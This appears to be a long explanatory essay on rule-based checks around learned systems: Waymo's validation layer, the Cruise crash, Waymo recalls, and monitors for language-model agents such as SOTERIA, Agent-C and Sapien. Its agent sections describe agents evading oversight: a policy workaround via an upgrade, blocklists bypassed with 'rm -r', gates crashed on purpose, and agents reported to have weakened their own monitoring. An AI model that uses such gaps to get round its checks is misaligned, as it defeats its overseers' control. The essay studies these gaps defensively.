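Waymo, which runs the largest driverless taxi service in the US, puts a check after its learned driver instead of running a second driver beside it. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (December 2025) describes a separate validation layer on board the car that verifies each trajectory the driving model generates. The parts of the model pass one another learned embeddings, which are long lists of numbers that carry rich information but have no agreed meaning. The model also outputs structured descriptions of objects and road elements.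 These make the check possible, because a rule about following distance or lane boundaries can use them but not the embeddings.

At least part of Waymo's validation layer is learned, though the description above would also fit a set of hand-written checks. In August 2026, Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* described the layer as "AI-based". It tests each trajectory against hard physical constraints and traffic laws, using techniques such as reinforcement learning and reasoning inspired by generative AI.

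Waymo has a plausible reason for this. Physical limits fit into formulas, but traffic law often needs interpretation. For example, a police officer's wave can override a red light, and no one has a formula for recognising that wave. But a trained guard has an error rate instead of a proof. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the driving model proposes a dangerous trajectory once in 10,000 miles and the guard misses one in a thousand of these. If the errors are independent, a dangerous trajectory gets through once in 10 million miles. If half of the dangerous trajectories result from a misreading of the road that the guard shares, one gets through about every 20,000 miles. Some shared errors are likely in Waymo's design, because the part of the model that generates trajectories also produces signals for validating them.

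### The case for removing the written code

Tesla took the opposite approach. Its release notes for version 12 of its Full Self-Driving software, which reached customers in early 2024, described a single end-to-end neural network for city streets that replaced more than 300,000 lines of hand-written C++. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* names Wayve and Waabi as other companies developing end-to-end systems.

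One argument for removing the written code is that the interfaces between components lose information. If one component passes the next a list of objects with positions and speeds, the list omits any detail that nobody thought to include, such as whether a pedestrian is looking at a phone. A network trained end to end can learn to use such details. Another argument is that written code accumulates exceptions. Each strange junction needs another condition, which may conflict with earlier ones. A network can learn from more examples of strange junctions without anyone having to state what they have in common.

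Waymo accepts much of this. It began with many specialised models, including one for detecting pedestrians and another for traffic lights, but now says that such a collection becomes unmaintainable at scale. It prefers a few large models that let data, "rather than brittle human priors", determine what matters, and it trains its driving model end to end. The companies therefore disagree more about whether a separate component should be able to reject the network's proposals than about whether a network should do the driving.

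Srikanth Thirumalai, who runs Waymo's onboard software, told Axios that even the best AI models hallucinate and that there is no chance to "hit refresh" in a car. He said Waymo had tried pure end-to-end systems and found that they did not meet its safety standard at the scale it operates. Waymo would be in a good position to know, but neither the interview nor the accompanying post gives any results from those trials. Axios notes that the standards Waymo recommends would favour a company with its long head start.

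Waymo's strongest evidence is its driving record. By December 2025, it reported a serious-injury crash rate less than a tenth that of human drivers, and by August 2026 its cars had driven over 200 million miles without anyone at the wheel. Human drivers would have about seven fatal accidents over that distance, based on figures used by Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, so the mileage is enough for a meaningful comparison. But it is less than 1% of the 30 billion miles needed to test their more ambitious target.

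But the record is for the entire system, including its laser and radar sensors and detailed maps, so it can't show how many crashes the validation layer prevented. The Axios article reports the end-to-end companies' claims of humanlike reasoning but gives no crash rates for them. The most informative experiment would compare the same learned driver with and without the validation layer on the same roads. Waymo could run this in simulation, or count how often the layer rejects a trajectory on the road and work out what would have happened otherwise.

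### The Cruise crash

An accident in San Francisco on the evening of 2 October 2023 shows in unusual detail what can go wrong between perception and a written rule. The car belonged to Cruise, a robotaxi company that General Motors owned. Cruise (2024) filed an investigation report with California regulators that included a technical analysis by Exponent, an engineering firm Cruise had hired. Exponent reconstructed the sequence from the car's own recordings:

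| Seconds from contact | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | A Nissan in the next lane hits a pedestrian at about 22 mph. The robotaxi, travelling at about 18 mph, predicts that neither will enter its path. |
| −0.8 | The pedestrian lands in the robotaxi's lane. |
| −0.25 | The robotaxi detects something in its way and starts to brake and steer. |
| 0 | The robotaxi hits the pedestrian at 18.6 mph and classifies the impact as a side collision. |
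| 1.8 | It stops for less than a tenth of a second, then moves off to pull over. |
| 5.8 | A mismatch in the rotation of its wheels triggers an immediate stop. |
| 8.8 | It comes to rest after dragging the pedestrian about 20 feet, at up to 7.7 mph. |

Exponent concluded that the first impact may have been unavoidable. To avoid it, the robotaxi would have had to start braking at the moment the pedestrian landed, and a reasonable human driver would probably have hit the pedestrian too. But after the impact, an alert human driver would have known the car had hit something and would not have driven on without finding out what.

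The robotaxi drove on because its software got the location of the impact wrong. Its collision-detection system detected the contact, then used the latest tracking data to determine which side of the car had been hit. The pedestrian was lying so close to the front of the car that the laser sensors used for tracking could detect only a raised leg, bent towards the next lane. The track therefore placed the pedestrian beside the car. The car would have made an emergency stop after a frontal collision, but its response to a side collision was to stop in the outermost lane, a manoeuvre meant to get it out of moving traffic.

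An error in the stored map also contributed. The car first stopped in the outermost lane, so it should not have needed to move. But the map had the wrong label for the edge of that lane, and the software did not accept the location as a place to stop. With a correct map, the car would presumably have stayed where it was, despite misjudging the collision.

### How much of the response was a written rule

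Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, describes a collision-detection system that either pulled the car over or kept it stationary, depending on what the car had hit, where the impact was and how severe it seemed. Exponent adds that the system assigned each collision a severity level based on the likelihood of injury and prescribed a stopping manoeuvre. The system treated anything that was not a motor vehicle or other large object as a vulnerable road user, the category that includes pedestrians. Cruise's engineers had also documented their criteria for an acceptable place to pull over and the reasons for them.

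All of this suggests that people wrote the rule that made the car pull over, and that a learned or partly learned perception system misidentified the type of collision. The same report describes the car's system for predicting movement as deep learning, but doesn't use such terms for the collision response. Most of the details are blacked out in the published copy, including the tables in the section on collisions, so training could still have played a role in estimating severity.

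The crash therefore falls mainly under wrong readings of the world, one of the four terms in the bound on harm. A proof that the code implemented Cruise's rules correctly would not have helped the pedestrian. Better classification would not have helped either, because although the car no longer identified the pedestrian as a person, it treated unidentified objects as people for this purpose.

The rule itself was also partly to blame, because it let the car drive off after a side impact with a possible pedestrian without first establishing where that person was. If the rule had required the car to stay still after any contact with a vulnerable road user until a human had checked, the car would not have moved, even with the same bad track and the same bad map. Under that rule, robotaxis would block traffic after minor bumps and might be hit from behind. When designers can't improve perception,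 they can sometimes choose a rule whose safe action doesn't depend on the detail that perception is most likely to get wrong.

Another written rule eventually stopped the car. Cruise had defined a series of "degraded states", each with its own response to a hardware or software failure. They were not designed to detect a trapped pedestrian, but as the car dragged her, its left rear wheel turned at a different rate from the others. The software classified the mismatch as a fault and triggered an immediate stop, four seconds after the car had started to pull over.

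Cruise estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven just over 5 million miles, which at those rates gives a 5% to 39% chance of encountering at least one such collision, so Cruise could easily have driven that far without discovering the flaw. With a written table of responses, a reviewer can also look for the flaw by going through the entries and checking what happens if each input is wrong. The table also makes a failure easier to explain afterwards. Exponent could trace the dragging to a particular misjudged input and a mislabelled lane, which would be much harder with a network that turned pixels directly into steering.

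California suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October, accusing the company of failing to disclose the dragging. Two days later, Cruise paused its driverless fleet, and in November it recalled the software on 950 vehicles. According to the recall report, the car would have remained stationary with the updated collision-detection system.

### Waymo's closed lanes

In 2026, Waymo's cars repeatedly did things that a check against traffic laws should prevent. In April, six cars drove past ramp-closure signs into planned freeway construction zones in Phoenix. On 18 May, seven drove between cones into lanes under construction in the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo reported these events to NHTSA in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which covers 3,871 vehicles.

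The filing leaves the field for the cause blank. According to its description of the defect, the cars gave too much weight to avoiding other hazards on the freeway "and/or" did not recognise the construction zone. If a car did not recognise the zone, the validation layer may have received a description of an open lane, in which case driving there would have passed a check of traffic law. If the car recognised the zone but gave more weight to another hazard, perception worked and the decision was wrong. The filing doesn't specify how many of the 13 cars failed in each way, or whether the validation layer examined and approved these trajectories.

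Waymo restricted freeway driving in May until it could identify and address the root causes. It resumed on 25 June after a software update, so it presumably had a fuller explanation by then. The update improved recognition of construction zones and gave them higher priority over other hazards, which suggests that both failures played some part. It also made cars slow down when they detected that they might be in a construction zone.

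The problem came back in eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). One day after cars entered an active construction zone, another car drove briefly onto the shoulder while trying to pass police who were holding back traffic. California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety", and Waymo then stopped driverless freeway trips nationwide. Waymo's recall covers 4,488 vehicles. The company reported no collisions or injuries from the incidents.

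Coverage of the November recall gives no fuller cause. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports Waymo's description of "unusual circumstances" in which a car may enter a closed lane and keep driving, but not why this happens. The published record therefore doesn't show whether a written rule, a learned component or the interface between them failed. RSS would not have ruled out this behaviour, because its following-distance formula concerns collisions, and a car can keep a safe distance from everything ahead of it while driving down a closed lane.

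Two other recalls show more clearly where a failure occurred. On 20 April, an empty Waymo car on a road with a 40 mph limit detected flood water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and drove in. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes the defect as slowing but not stopping after detecting the water. Unlike in the Cruise crash, the car's perception system detected the relevant hazard, but the car still chose the wrong action. A written rule to stop for any potentially impassable water would have covered this case, but it would also have made the car stop for some harmless puddles.

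The other recall followed a collision at an intersection where an officer was directing traffic. According to Claims Journal, the car had followed the officer's directions, but something then temporarily blocked its view of the officer. Waymo completed an update on 6 November. Three months earlier, it had said that its vision-language model, a network that combines images with general knowledge, helps its cars understand things such as police hand signals. The car has to recognise a signal and also remember that it still applies when the officer is out of sight.

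Priorities that designers build in can cause problems too. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) concerns cars that stopped for a school bus, then set off again before the bus had turned off its red lights or retracted its stop arm. In describing the defect, Waymo mentions that it had designed its system to avoid holding up priority vehicles, including school buses. Critics of written code could cite this as a case where two reasonable requirements conflicted in a way nobody had considered. In November 2026, NHTSA began examining whether Waymo's software update had failed, because most of the reported violations happened after Waymo said it had deployed the update.

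Waymo's quick remedy for the floods and the closed lanes was to limit where its cars could go. After the flood, it used weather-related controls and map changes to keep cars away from faster roads when and where the risk of flooding was high. In November, it took its driverless cars off freeways altogether. Such a limit is a simple compiled component, and it works even if the car would not recognise any cones. It also reduces what the cars can do much more than a following-distance rule does, since Waymo gives up every driverless freeway trip to prevent a small number of dangerous ones. As of late November, the company was still working on a remedy for the closed-lane failures.

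## Language-model agents behind enforced rules

Rules are easier to check for software that handles bookings and refunds than for a car, where checking a rule depends on sensor readings of the road. A language-model *agent* works by calling *tools*, functions such as "cancel reservation" that other software carries out. Each call names a tool and lists its arguments, so a monitor can read exactly which reservation the agent is trying to cancel. Companies also have written rules for this kind of work, which engineers can translate into enforceable ones.

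Developers usually put those rules in the agent's instructions and rely on the model to follow them. In *Reason Less, Verify More*, Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) examined what happens when nothing else enforces them, using GPT-4o-mini, a small model, as a customer-service agent for a simulated airline. The airline's cancellation tool accepts any well-formed request, even one the rules forbid. In 78% of the failures they observed, the database ended up wrong but no tool had reported an error, so neither the agent nor anyone reading its log had a signal that something had gone wrong.

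### One airline rule, from prose to a blocked call

One of the airline's rules is that an agent must verify that no flight has been flown before cancelling a reservation. He, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *SOTERIA*, use it to illustrate a system of the same name. They first turn the rule into a formula over the agent's call history:

∀c : Cancel. ∃c′ : No-Flown. c′ ≺ c ∧ c′.id = c.id ∧ c′.result = true

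Here c and c′ are tool calls, ∀ means "for every", ∃ means "there is", and ≺ means "came before". No-Flown is a tool that returns "true" if nobody has yet flown any flight on the reservation. The formula requires every cancellation to come after a No-Flown call that returned "true" for the same reservation. The history "look up RES123, cancel RES123" violates the formula. So does a history in which the agent checked a different reservation, or checked the right one and received "false". The formula doesn't limit how long ago the check took place, so a check at the start of a long conversation still counts, even if a flight has departed since.

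Before it calls any tool, the agent must write a plan in a small programming language. In the paper's example, the plan looks up the reservation, works out how long ago the customer booked, cancels if that was within 24 hours and otherwise refuses, but it leaves out the flown check. Dafny, an automatic program verifier, examines every path through the plan, logs the calls each path would make, and tries to prove the formula at the end of each path. On the path that cancels, the log contains a Cancel call and no No-Flown call, so the proof fails. SOTERIA rejects the plan and sends the model the formula that failed, and the model tries again, up to eight times. The verifier also checks that the plan cannot get stuck and that every call meets the tool's own requirements, such as a positive payment amount.

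SOTERIA also has a run-time monitor, because by default the agent may depart from a verified plan. Sometimes no plan passes in time, and the agent proceeds with one that the verifier has only partly approved. The monitor adds each proposed call to the history and evaluates the formulas before the tool runs. If the agent looks up RES123 and immediately tries to cancel it, the monitor finds no earlier No-Flown call, blocks the cancellation and returns a message naming the missing check. The agent then calls No-Flown. If the result is "true", the agent's next attempt to cancel goes through. If it is "false", the monitor blocks every further attempt. The monitor doesn't need a theorem prover at run time, because the history is a finite list that an ordinary program can search.

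Checking the agent's plan covers rules that blocking actions cannot enforce. For example, one file-handling rule requires the agent to read a file back after writing it. The agent breaks this rule by stopping before the read, which neither a monitor nor a shield can prevent. The plan verifier can reject any plan in which a write has no later read, and the monitor then checks at the end of the task whether any required reads are still missing.

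### What SOTERIA gained and what it cost

He and colleagues tested SOTERIA on 207 tasks from three benchmarks: 50 in airline customer service, 114 in retail customer service, and 43 from Toolathlon, a collection of long office and computing jobs. They used four models: GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. As baselines, they ran the same models unguarded and with three existing guards, one of which has a language model judge each call. With SOTERIA, all four models conformed to the specifications in every run. The best baseline result was 93% of tasks without a violation. Models with SOTERIA both completed the task and avoided violations 1.7 times as often, on average, as the best baselines.

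The perfect score follows from the design, because the researchers counted violations using the same formulas that the monitor enforces. It confirms that the monitor works, but it cannot reveal a formula that misstates the airline's rule. SOTERIA relies on people to catch such errors. A language model drafted the formulas, and the researchers went through the rules clause by clause, validated the drafts by hand and wrote the missing ones. This took a few hours per benchmark and produced 24 formulas for the airline, 33 for the shop and 41 for Toolathlon. The researchers also corrected some formulas and added others while auditing the results, so they had seen the test tasks before they settled on the final set.

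The results for Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest of the four models, show how much the effect varied:

| Benchmark | Unguarded, finished | Unguarded, finished without a violation | Best baseline, without a violation | SOTERIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 64.0% | 52.0% | 56.0% | 88.0% |
| Retail | 53.5% | 46.5% | 46.5% | 90.4% |
| Toolathlon | 30.2% | 11.6% | 11.6% | 18.6% |

Part of the 1.7-fold gain comes from the scoring, which gives no credit for a finished task that contains a violation. If violations are ignored, the unguarded agents finished 37.6% of tasks on average across the twelve combinations of model and benchmark, and those with SOTERIA finished 46.9%, or 1.25 times as many. On Toolathlon, Opus and Haiku both finished far fewer tasks with SOTERIA than without it (9.3% against 16.3% for Haiku). An employer who cared only about finished work would count that as a loss of capability.

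In retail, most of Opus's gain came from the plan. The unguarded model often gathered everything it needed for an exchange or a refund and then transferred the customer to a human. It made the required change in only 57% of the tasks that needed one. The plan specified which change to make and when. The monitor mattered more in the airline tests, where the researchers added the components one at a time. It raised Gemini's success rate from 38% to 62% while the share of tasks finished stayed at 62%, so it removed violations from tasks that Gemini was already finishing.

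SOTERIA's advantage also depends on how many attempts the planner gets. In five repeated airline runs with GPT-5.4-mini and only three planning retries, it averaged 50.8% success. AgentSpec, a monitor without a plan, averaged 48.0%, and the confidence intervals overlapped. Planning raised the cost of an airline task with Opus from $0.32 to $0.80, since SOTERIA writes a new plan at every turn of the conversation. Toolathlon tasks need only one plan, and their cost fell from $0.97 to $0.43 because the agent wasted fewer steps.

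### Four small gates

Reddy and colleagues used a much simpler method on the same airline benchmark, with no plan or prover. They wrote four *gates*, short Python functions that read the proposed call and the current database and then allow or reject the call. One gate checks whether a reservation is eligible for cancellation. The others check baggage charges, prevent changes to the number of passengers, and require the agent to read a record before changing it. Adding the gates raised GPT-4o-mini's success rate from 29.6% to 42.0% over five attempts at each of 50 tasks. With fifteen new attempts per task, the rate rose from 30.8% to 43.1%, so the gain was not due to chance.

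Blocking forbidden changes helps the agent finish these tasks. Such a change leaves the database in a state that counts as failure, and the agent has no reason to undo it. When the change is rejected instead, the agent gets a reason and can try something else. The researchers acknowledge that the reason itself may account for part of the gain.

They then compared each rejected call with the benchmark's reference solution and counted a block as correct if the reference solution also avoided that change. This audit included a fifth gate, for basic-economy tickets, in addition to the original four.

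| Gate | Times it fired | Times it was right | Change in success when removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancellation eligibility | 161 | 161 | −2 |
| Read before changing | 90 | 70 | +3 |
| Baggage charges | 42 | 2 | +3 |
| Basic economy | 18 | 15 | +6 |
| Passenger count | 9 | 9 | +4 |

The cancellation gate was right every time, but the baggage gate was right only 5% of the time. Both are deterministic, so the baggage gate repeats its mistakes whenever it is given the same call and the same database. The agent completed slightly more tasks when the researchers removed any gate except the cancellation gate, although they report no margins of error for these changes. Even the passenger-count gate, which never blocked a legitimate call, did not help the agent finish more tasks. A gate can prevent a violation but leave the agent not knowing how to proceed. In one task, the agent kept getting the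 same rejection and failed all five attempts.

The cancellation gate was most useful against deception. In one task, the customer gives false information to obtain a cancellation that the rules forbid. Agents with the gate handled this correctly in all 16 attempts in each configuration, while agents without it did so in at most one of 16. The gate takes the booking time from the database, so what the customer says does not affect it.

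Gates added little where the tools already enforced the rules. The benchmark's retail tools return an error when an agent tries something prohibited, such as cancelling an order that has already shipped. On eight retail tasks, success was 62.5% without gates and 57.8% with them, a difference that could be due to chance. Most of the drop came from a coding mistake that made a gate block corrected requests. The result supports the view that SOTERIA's large retail gain came from its plans. It also suggests that a company that controls its own tools has a simpler option: putting the check inside the tool, where every caller has to pass it.

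### When the check itself crashes

A gate is a program, so it can crash, for instance on a reservation with no recorded booking time. The designer has to decide in advance whether a crash lets the call through (*fail-open*) or blocks it (*fail-closed*). Reddy and colleagues chose fail-open so that bugs in their gates would not stop legitimate work. Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026), in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, chose fail-closed for an agent that works with hospital records.

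If a gate crashes on one call in a thousand, failing closed wrongly blocks at most one call in a thousand. Failing open lets through any violation among those calls, and this may be more than one violation in a thousand, because unusual records are more likely both to crash a check and to involve a forbidden request. An attacker who discovers what crashes the gate can also crash it deliberately. But failing closed is safer only where doing nothing is safe. A cancellation can usually wait until someone repairs the gate, whereas a hospital agent that cannot enter an urgent order might harm a patient.

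A system can fail closed in one respect and open in another. Mondl and colleagues wrote their rules in Cedar, an open-source language from Amazon Web Services for stating who may do what. If the rule engine crashes, the system blocks the call. But their rule set begins by permitting everything and then forbids particular calls. Several of the forbidding rules apply only if a record of the session is available. If that record is missing and nothing crashes, the system can allow calls that those rules would have forbidden.

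### How much of the check a model writes

People wrote the gates and validated SOTERIA's formulas. Other systems give more of this work to language models and differ in when the check happens.

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes Agent-C, a system that applies mostly hand-written rules while the model is still generating a tool call. For example, a rule can let the agent open an order only if it has already identified the customer and the order belongs to that customer. A solver checks whether the history, with the new call added, could still be continued in a way that satisfies every rule. If it couldn't, Agent-C discards the call and has the model generate another. This test is weaker than a shield's, which requires that the agent can stay safe whatever its environment does. If a receipt must follow every payment, Agent-C allows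 a payment because a receipt could follow, even if the receipt tool turns out to be broken.

On 17 retail tasks in which a simulated customer pursues a forbidden goal, an unguarded Claude Sonnet 4.5 carried out the harmful sequence of actions 29% of the time. With Agent-C, it never did. On ordinary retail tasks, Agent-C raised Claude's success rate from 76.5% to 80.5% and that of Qwen3-32B, a weaker model, from 25.5% to 53.3%. Across all the ordinary tasks, the checks made Qwen's runs 44% longer on average.

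Mondl and colleagues use one language model to translate the rules into Cedar, Cedar's own tools to check the result for syntax errors and contradictions, and further models to judge whether it matches the original text. They started from 88 synthetic rules for a medical-records agent. An earlier team had hand-coded 23 of these, and Mondl and colleagues covered substantially more. They then replayed recorded runs through the new rules, which blocked something in 94% to 100% of the ordinary runs where the agent tried to change a record.

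Mondl and colleagues present this as evidence of broad coverage, but the study didn't measure task success, so it leaves open whether an agent could work under the rules. The two rules that fired most often require the agent to restate the patient's identity and get the user's confirmation before any change. A live agent could respond to a block by asking for confirmation, but a recorded run can't change. Mondl and colleagues also warn that developers who find rules too restrictive tend to switch them off.

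*VeriGuard* (Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues, 2025) adds a proof. A model turns a security request into a Python function that decides whether to allow an action, and into formal constraints on that function. A verifier then proves that the function meets the constraints. The same misreading can affect the function and the constraints, since a model writes both. If the rule allows cancellation within 24 hours of booking, but the model takes this to mean within 24 hours of departure, both could contain the error and the proof would still succeed. Miculicich and colleagues accept that users must validate the constraints themselves.

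The VeriGuard experiments don't show that the proof added much safety. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, attacks on an unprotected agent succeeded 52% of the time on average, and VeriGuard reduced this to zero. But a language model that judged each action also reduced it to zero, and when the researchers added VeriGuard's components one by one, attack success reached zero before the proof step. Agents did complete more tasks with VeriGuard than with the judge, 63% compared with 40%. Much of that advantage may come from how VeriGuard responds to a violation. Agents finished 45% of tasks when it only halted the offending tool, and 63% when it also explained the violation and asked for a new plan. When it explained the violation without halting the tool, 12% of attacks succeeded.

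*Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that fixed rules don't suit a general-purpose assistant, because whether it should send money depends on whether the user asked it to refund someone or to summarize the inbox. In the paper's system, a model therefore writes a new specification for every request. For "pay my Acme invoice", the specification would require the agent to read the invoice list first and then allow one payment, to Acme, for an amount on that list. An algorithm compiles the specification into an automaton that tracks which calls are allowed next. The model that writes the specification normally sees only the user's request and the tools' documentation, so a malicious email in the inbox cannot influence it.

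Across four models, agents using Sapien completed only one to five fewer of the 97 short tasks in the AgentDojo benchmark than they did without it. To measure safety, the researchers assumed that an attacker had complete control of the agent and checked whether the specification still allowed the attack. The specifications ruled out 93% to 95% of attacks on AgentDojo and 62% to 85% on Toolathlon. Writing a specification for each request takes time, and the average Toolathlon task with Gemini 3.8 Flash took 679 seconds with Sapien, compared with 548 without it.

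| System | Who writes the specification | What else a model supplies to the check |
|---|---|---|
| Gates, by Reddy and colleagues | People | Nothing |
| Agent-C, by Kamath and colleagues | People, or a model in one test | A record that the user has approved an action |
| SOTERIA, by He and colleagues | A model drafts, people validate | The plan |
| Cedar rules, by Mondl and colleagues | A model, with automatic and model-based checks | Nothing |
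| VeriGuard, by Miculicich and colleagues | A model, with validation left to users | The checking function and its inputs at run time |
| Sapien, by Tiffany and colleagues | A model, for each request | Some yes-or-no judgements |

### Prose that doesn't translate cleanly

Even formulas that people have validated can allow more than the rule does. The airline pays $100 per passenger for a cancelled flight and $50 for a delayed one. SOTERIA's formulas require that the flight was cancelled or delayed and that the amount is either $100 or $50 per passenger, but they don't match each amount to its event. An agent could pay a family of four $400 for a delay that entitles them to $200, and the monitor would record no violation.

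The formulas also fail to block a workaround that He and colleagues describe, in which an unguarded agent upgraded a reservation to business class so that it would qualify for cancellation. They say the rules don't permit this. Their cancellation formula accepts any earlier lookup that shows a business-class cabin, and no formula in their airline list forbids the upgrade. An agent under the monitor could therefore upgrade the reservation, look it up again, do the flown check and then cancel it.

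Translations can also be too strict. One of the hospital rules requires the agent to restate the patient's name together with the date of birth, the record number or both. According to the comments in the Cedar rule file, the program that feeds this check looks for the record number and the date of birth. An agent that gave the name and date of birth would follow the written rule, but the check might still block its change.

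It is hard to tell from these studies how well language models translate rules. Kamath and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write the retail rules for Agent-C, and the results were the same as with hand-written rules, at full conformance and 42.1% success. That is encouraging, but the test used one benchmark and one small agent model, and two sets of rules can produce the same score yet differ in cases the benchmark doesn't cover. Sapien's generated specifications sometimes blocked legitimate work, for example by requiring "London Luxury Hotel" when the database contained "London Luxury". Others were looser than necessary, which accounted for 2% of the attacks it failed to rule out on AgentDojo and 16% on Toolathlon.

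Some rules can't become formulas because applying them takes judgement. Mondl and colleagues left out four whole sections of the hospital rules, including those on clinical reasoning and on how the agent presents itself. They also left out privacy rules such as summarising a record instead of pasting it in full. Tiffany and colleagues let a specification call a language model to answer a narrow question, such as whether an email faithfully summarises a particular document. The model can be fooled, but its answer can only add a restriction. If it wrongly approves a summary, the automaton still ensures that the email goes to the person the user named.

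More than 80% of the attacks that Sapien failed to rule out depended on meaning in this way. In one, the user wants a summary of interview feedback, and the attacker wants the summary to present a rejection as a strong recommendation to hire. The specification can restrict the agent to writing one file with the right name, but deciding whether the contents are true would require another learned component.

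### Facts missing from the log

A check can use only recorded information. The retail rules allow a refund only to the original payment method or to a gift card, but the call history may not include how the customer paid. Agent-C therefore lets a rule query the shop's database directly. This is the best kind of evidence available here because neither the agent nor the customer supplies it.

For other rules, no such record exists. Many changes require the customer's explicit approval, which the customer gives in ordinary conversation. Kamath and colleagues added a tool that only records that the user has approved, so a rule can require that record before the change. But the agent decides when to call this tool. If it interprets "I suppose that might work" as a yes, the history contains an approval and the formula holds. A misread speed in a driverless car creates the same weakness, because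 in both cases the proof assumes that a learned component's report is correct.

Cedar has a different limitation. It keeps no history, so Mondl and colleagues wrote a separate program that reads the session and passes Cedar simple facts, such as whether the user has confirmed a change. Cedar's formal guarantees don't cover this program, so it becomes part of the trusted base. Because they were replaying old runs, they couldn't query the hospital database to see whether a patient existed, so they checked whether the agent had come across that patient earlier in the session.

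VeriGuard relies for nearly all its evidence on a language model, which reads the agent's text at run time and fills in the inputs to the proved function, such as the user's role. If the model enters "physician" for a receptionist, the function will give the receptionist a physician's permissions, even though it is working correctly.

### Actions and harms outside the rules

These checks do constrain the agent within their scope. An agent behind the cancellation gate cannot use the cancellation tool on an ineligible reservation, however persuasive the customer is, unless the gate crashes. But the checks are limited by how narrowly each rule describes an action. On Toolathlon, SOTERIA's formulas forbid terminal commands containing any of four strings, such as "rm -rf", which deletes a folder and everything in it. The command "rm -r reports" also deletes a folder but contains none of the four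 strings. The rule about reading a file back applies to the file-writing tool, so an agent that wrote the same file through the terminal would not have to read it back.

General-purpose tools make this problem much worse. An argument such as a payee's name can be checked by comparing two names, but a tool that runs arbitrary Python code can do almost anything, and it is much harder to determine what a program will do. Tiffany and colleagues removed such a tool from their Toolathlon tests and required each specification to restrict terminal commands. As a result, the agents failed a few tasks that would have used the tool. Sapien's results also provide little evidence about coding agents, which mainly write and run programs.

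Some harms involve no tool call. One AgentDojo attack only tries to make the agent say a particular sentence to the user, and it accounts for 36% of the attacks that Sapien failed to rule out there. A hijacked agent can also refuse to work, or leak information through the order of its permitted calls. And an agent could give a customer false information about a refund without violating any of the airline formulas.

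All six systems also depend on the agent having no way around the check. Tiffany and colleagues assume that every tool call passes through Sapien and that nothing can bypass it. A company can arrange this fairly easily for a customer-service agent with a dozen narrow tools, but it is harder for an agent with a terminal on the machine that runs its own monitor. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that some of its agents had weakened the monitoring meant to watch them. A rule against tampering with the monitor helps only if the monitor can detect every way of doing it, so it is safer to run the monitor where the agent has no access, and the underlying software has to enforce that separation.

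## Logical rules built into a perception network

A monitor can read a reservation number in a tool call, but nobody can write "stop for pedestrians" as a formula over the pixels of a camera image. Engineers therefore train a network to give a probability for each item on a list of *concepts*, such as "red light" or "pedestrian", and use fixed logic to compute the decision from those concepts.

*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with the rule "stop if there is a red light or a pedestrian". If the network assigns a probability of 0.9 to a red light and 0.2 to a pedestrian, and the two are independent, the probability that neither is present is 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08, so the rule gives stopping a probability of 0.92. DeepProbLog, a well-known system of this kind, does the same for larger rules by adding up the probabilities of all the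 concept combinations that lead to each decision.

Robot designers divide the work the same way. *Embodied Neuro-symbolic AI* (Wickramarachchi, Francis and Oltramari, 2026) describes a screw-fastening robot but reports no measurements. A vision model identifies a screw's thread size with 70% confidence, while design files supply the thread size and material of the hole. A planner checks that screw and hole are compatible and looks up the maximum torque in a table. If the vision model misreads the screw, the compatibility check can be wrong, but the torque limit is still right because it depends only on the design files.

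### Making forbidden combinations impossible

Rules can also apply to the concepts themselves. A network that scores each label separately can report that a traffic light is both red and green. A penalty during training can't rule out such contradictions. Ahmed, Teso and colleagues (2022), in *Semantic Probabilistic Layers for Neuro-Symbolic Learning*, instead replaced the network's last layer with one that computes:

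p(y | x) = q(y | x) · c(y) / Z

Here x is the image, y is a combination of labels, and q is the probability the network would give that combination without the rules. The factor c(y) is 1 if the combination satisfies the rules and 0 if it doesn't. Z is the total probability of all permitted combinations, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1 again.

A perception network might use three labels, "crossing", "pedestrian" and "cyclist", with the rule that anything crossing the road is a pedestrian or a cyclist. The network could give these labels independent probabilities of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.3.

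| Combination | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Crossing, neither pedestrian nor cyclist | 0.378 | 0 |
| Crossing, pedestrian only | 0.252 | 0.405 |
| Crossing, cyclist only | 0.162 | 0.260 |
| Crossing, both | 0.108 | 0.174 |
| Not crossing (four combinations) | 0.100 | 0.161 |

The network's most probable combination was the forbidden one. The layer removes it and divides the remaining probabilities by 0.622, which makes a crossing pedestrian the most probable answer. This answer satisfies the rule, but the layer adds no evidence about the image, so the answer can still be wrong, for example if the object is a plastic bag blowing across the road.

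The number of possible label combinations grows from eight with three labels to about 2.2 trillion with 41. Ahmed and colleagues avoid listing every combination by compiling the rules into a circuit of additions and multiplications that reuses intermediate results. The time per prediction is proportional to the size of the circuit, which can still be very large for complicated rules.

*PiShield* (Stoian, Tatomir and colleagues, 2024) presents a software package that adds a rule-enforcing layer to any network. The user lists the rules in a text file, and the layer corrects the network's outputs so that they satisfy the rules for every possible input. The rules can be logical statements or linear inequalities, such as a patient's maximum haemoglobin being at least the minimum. A "shield" in *PiShield* corrects a single set of outputs, unlike the shields that protect reinforcement-learning agents,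 which look ahead.

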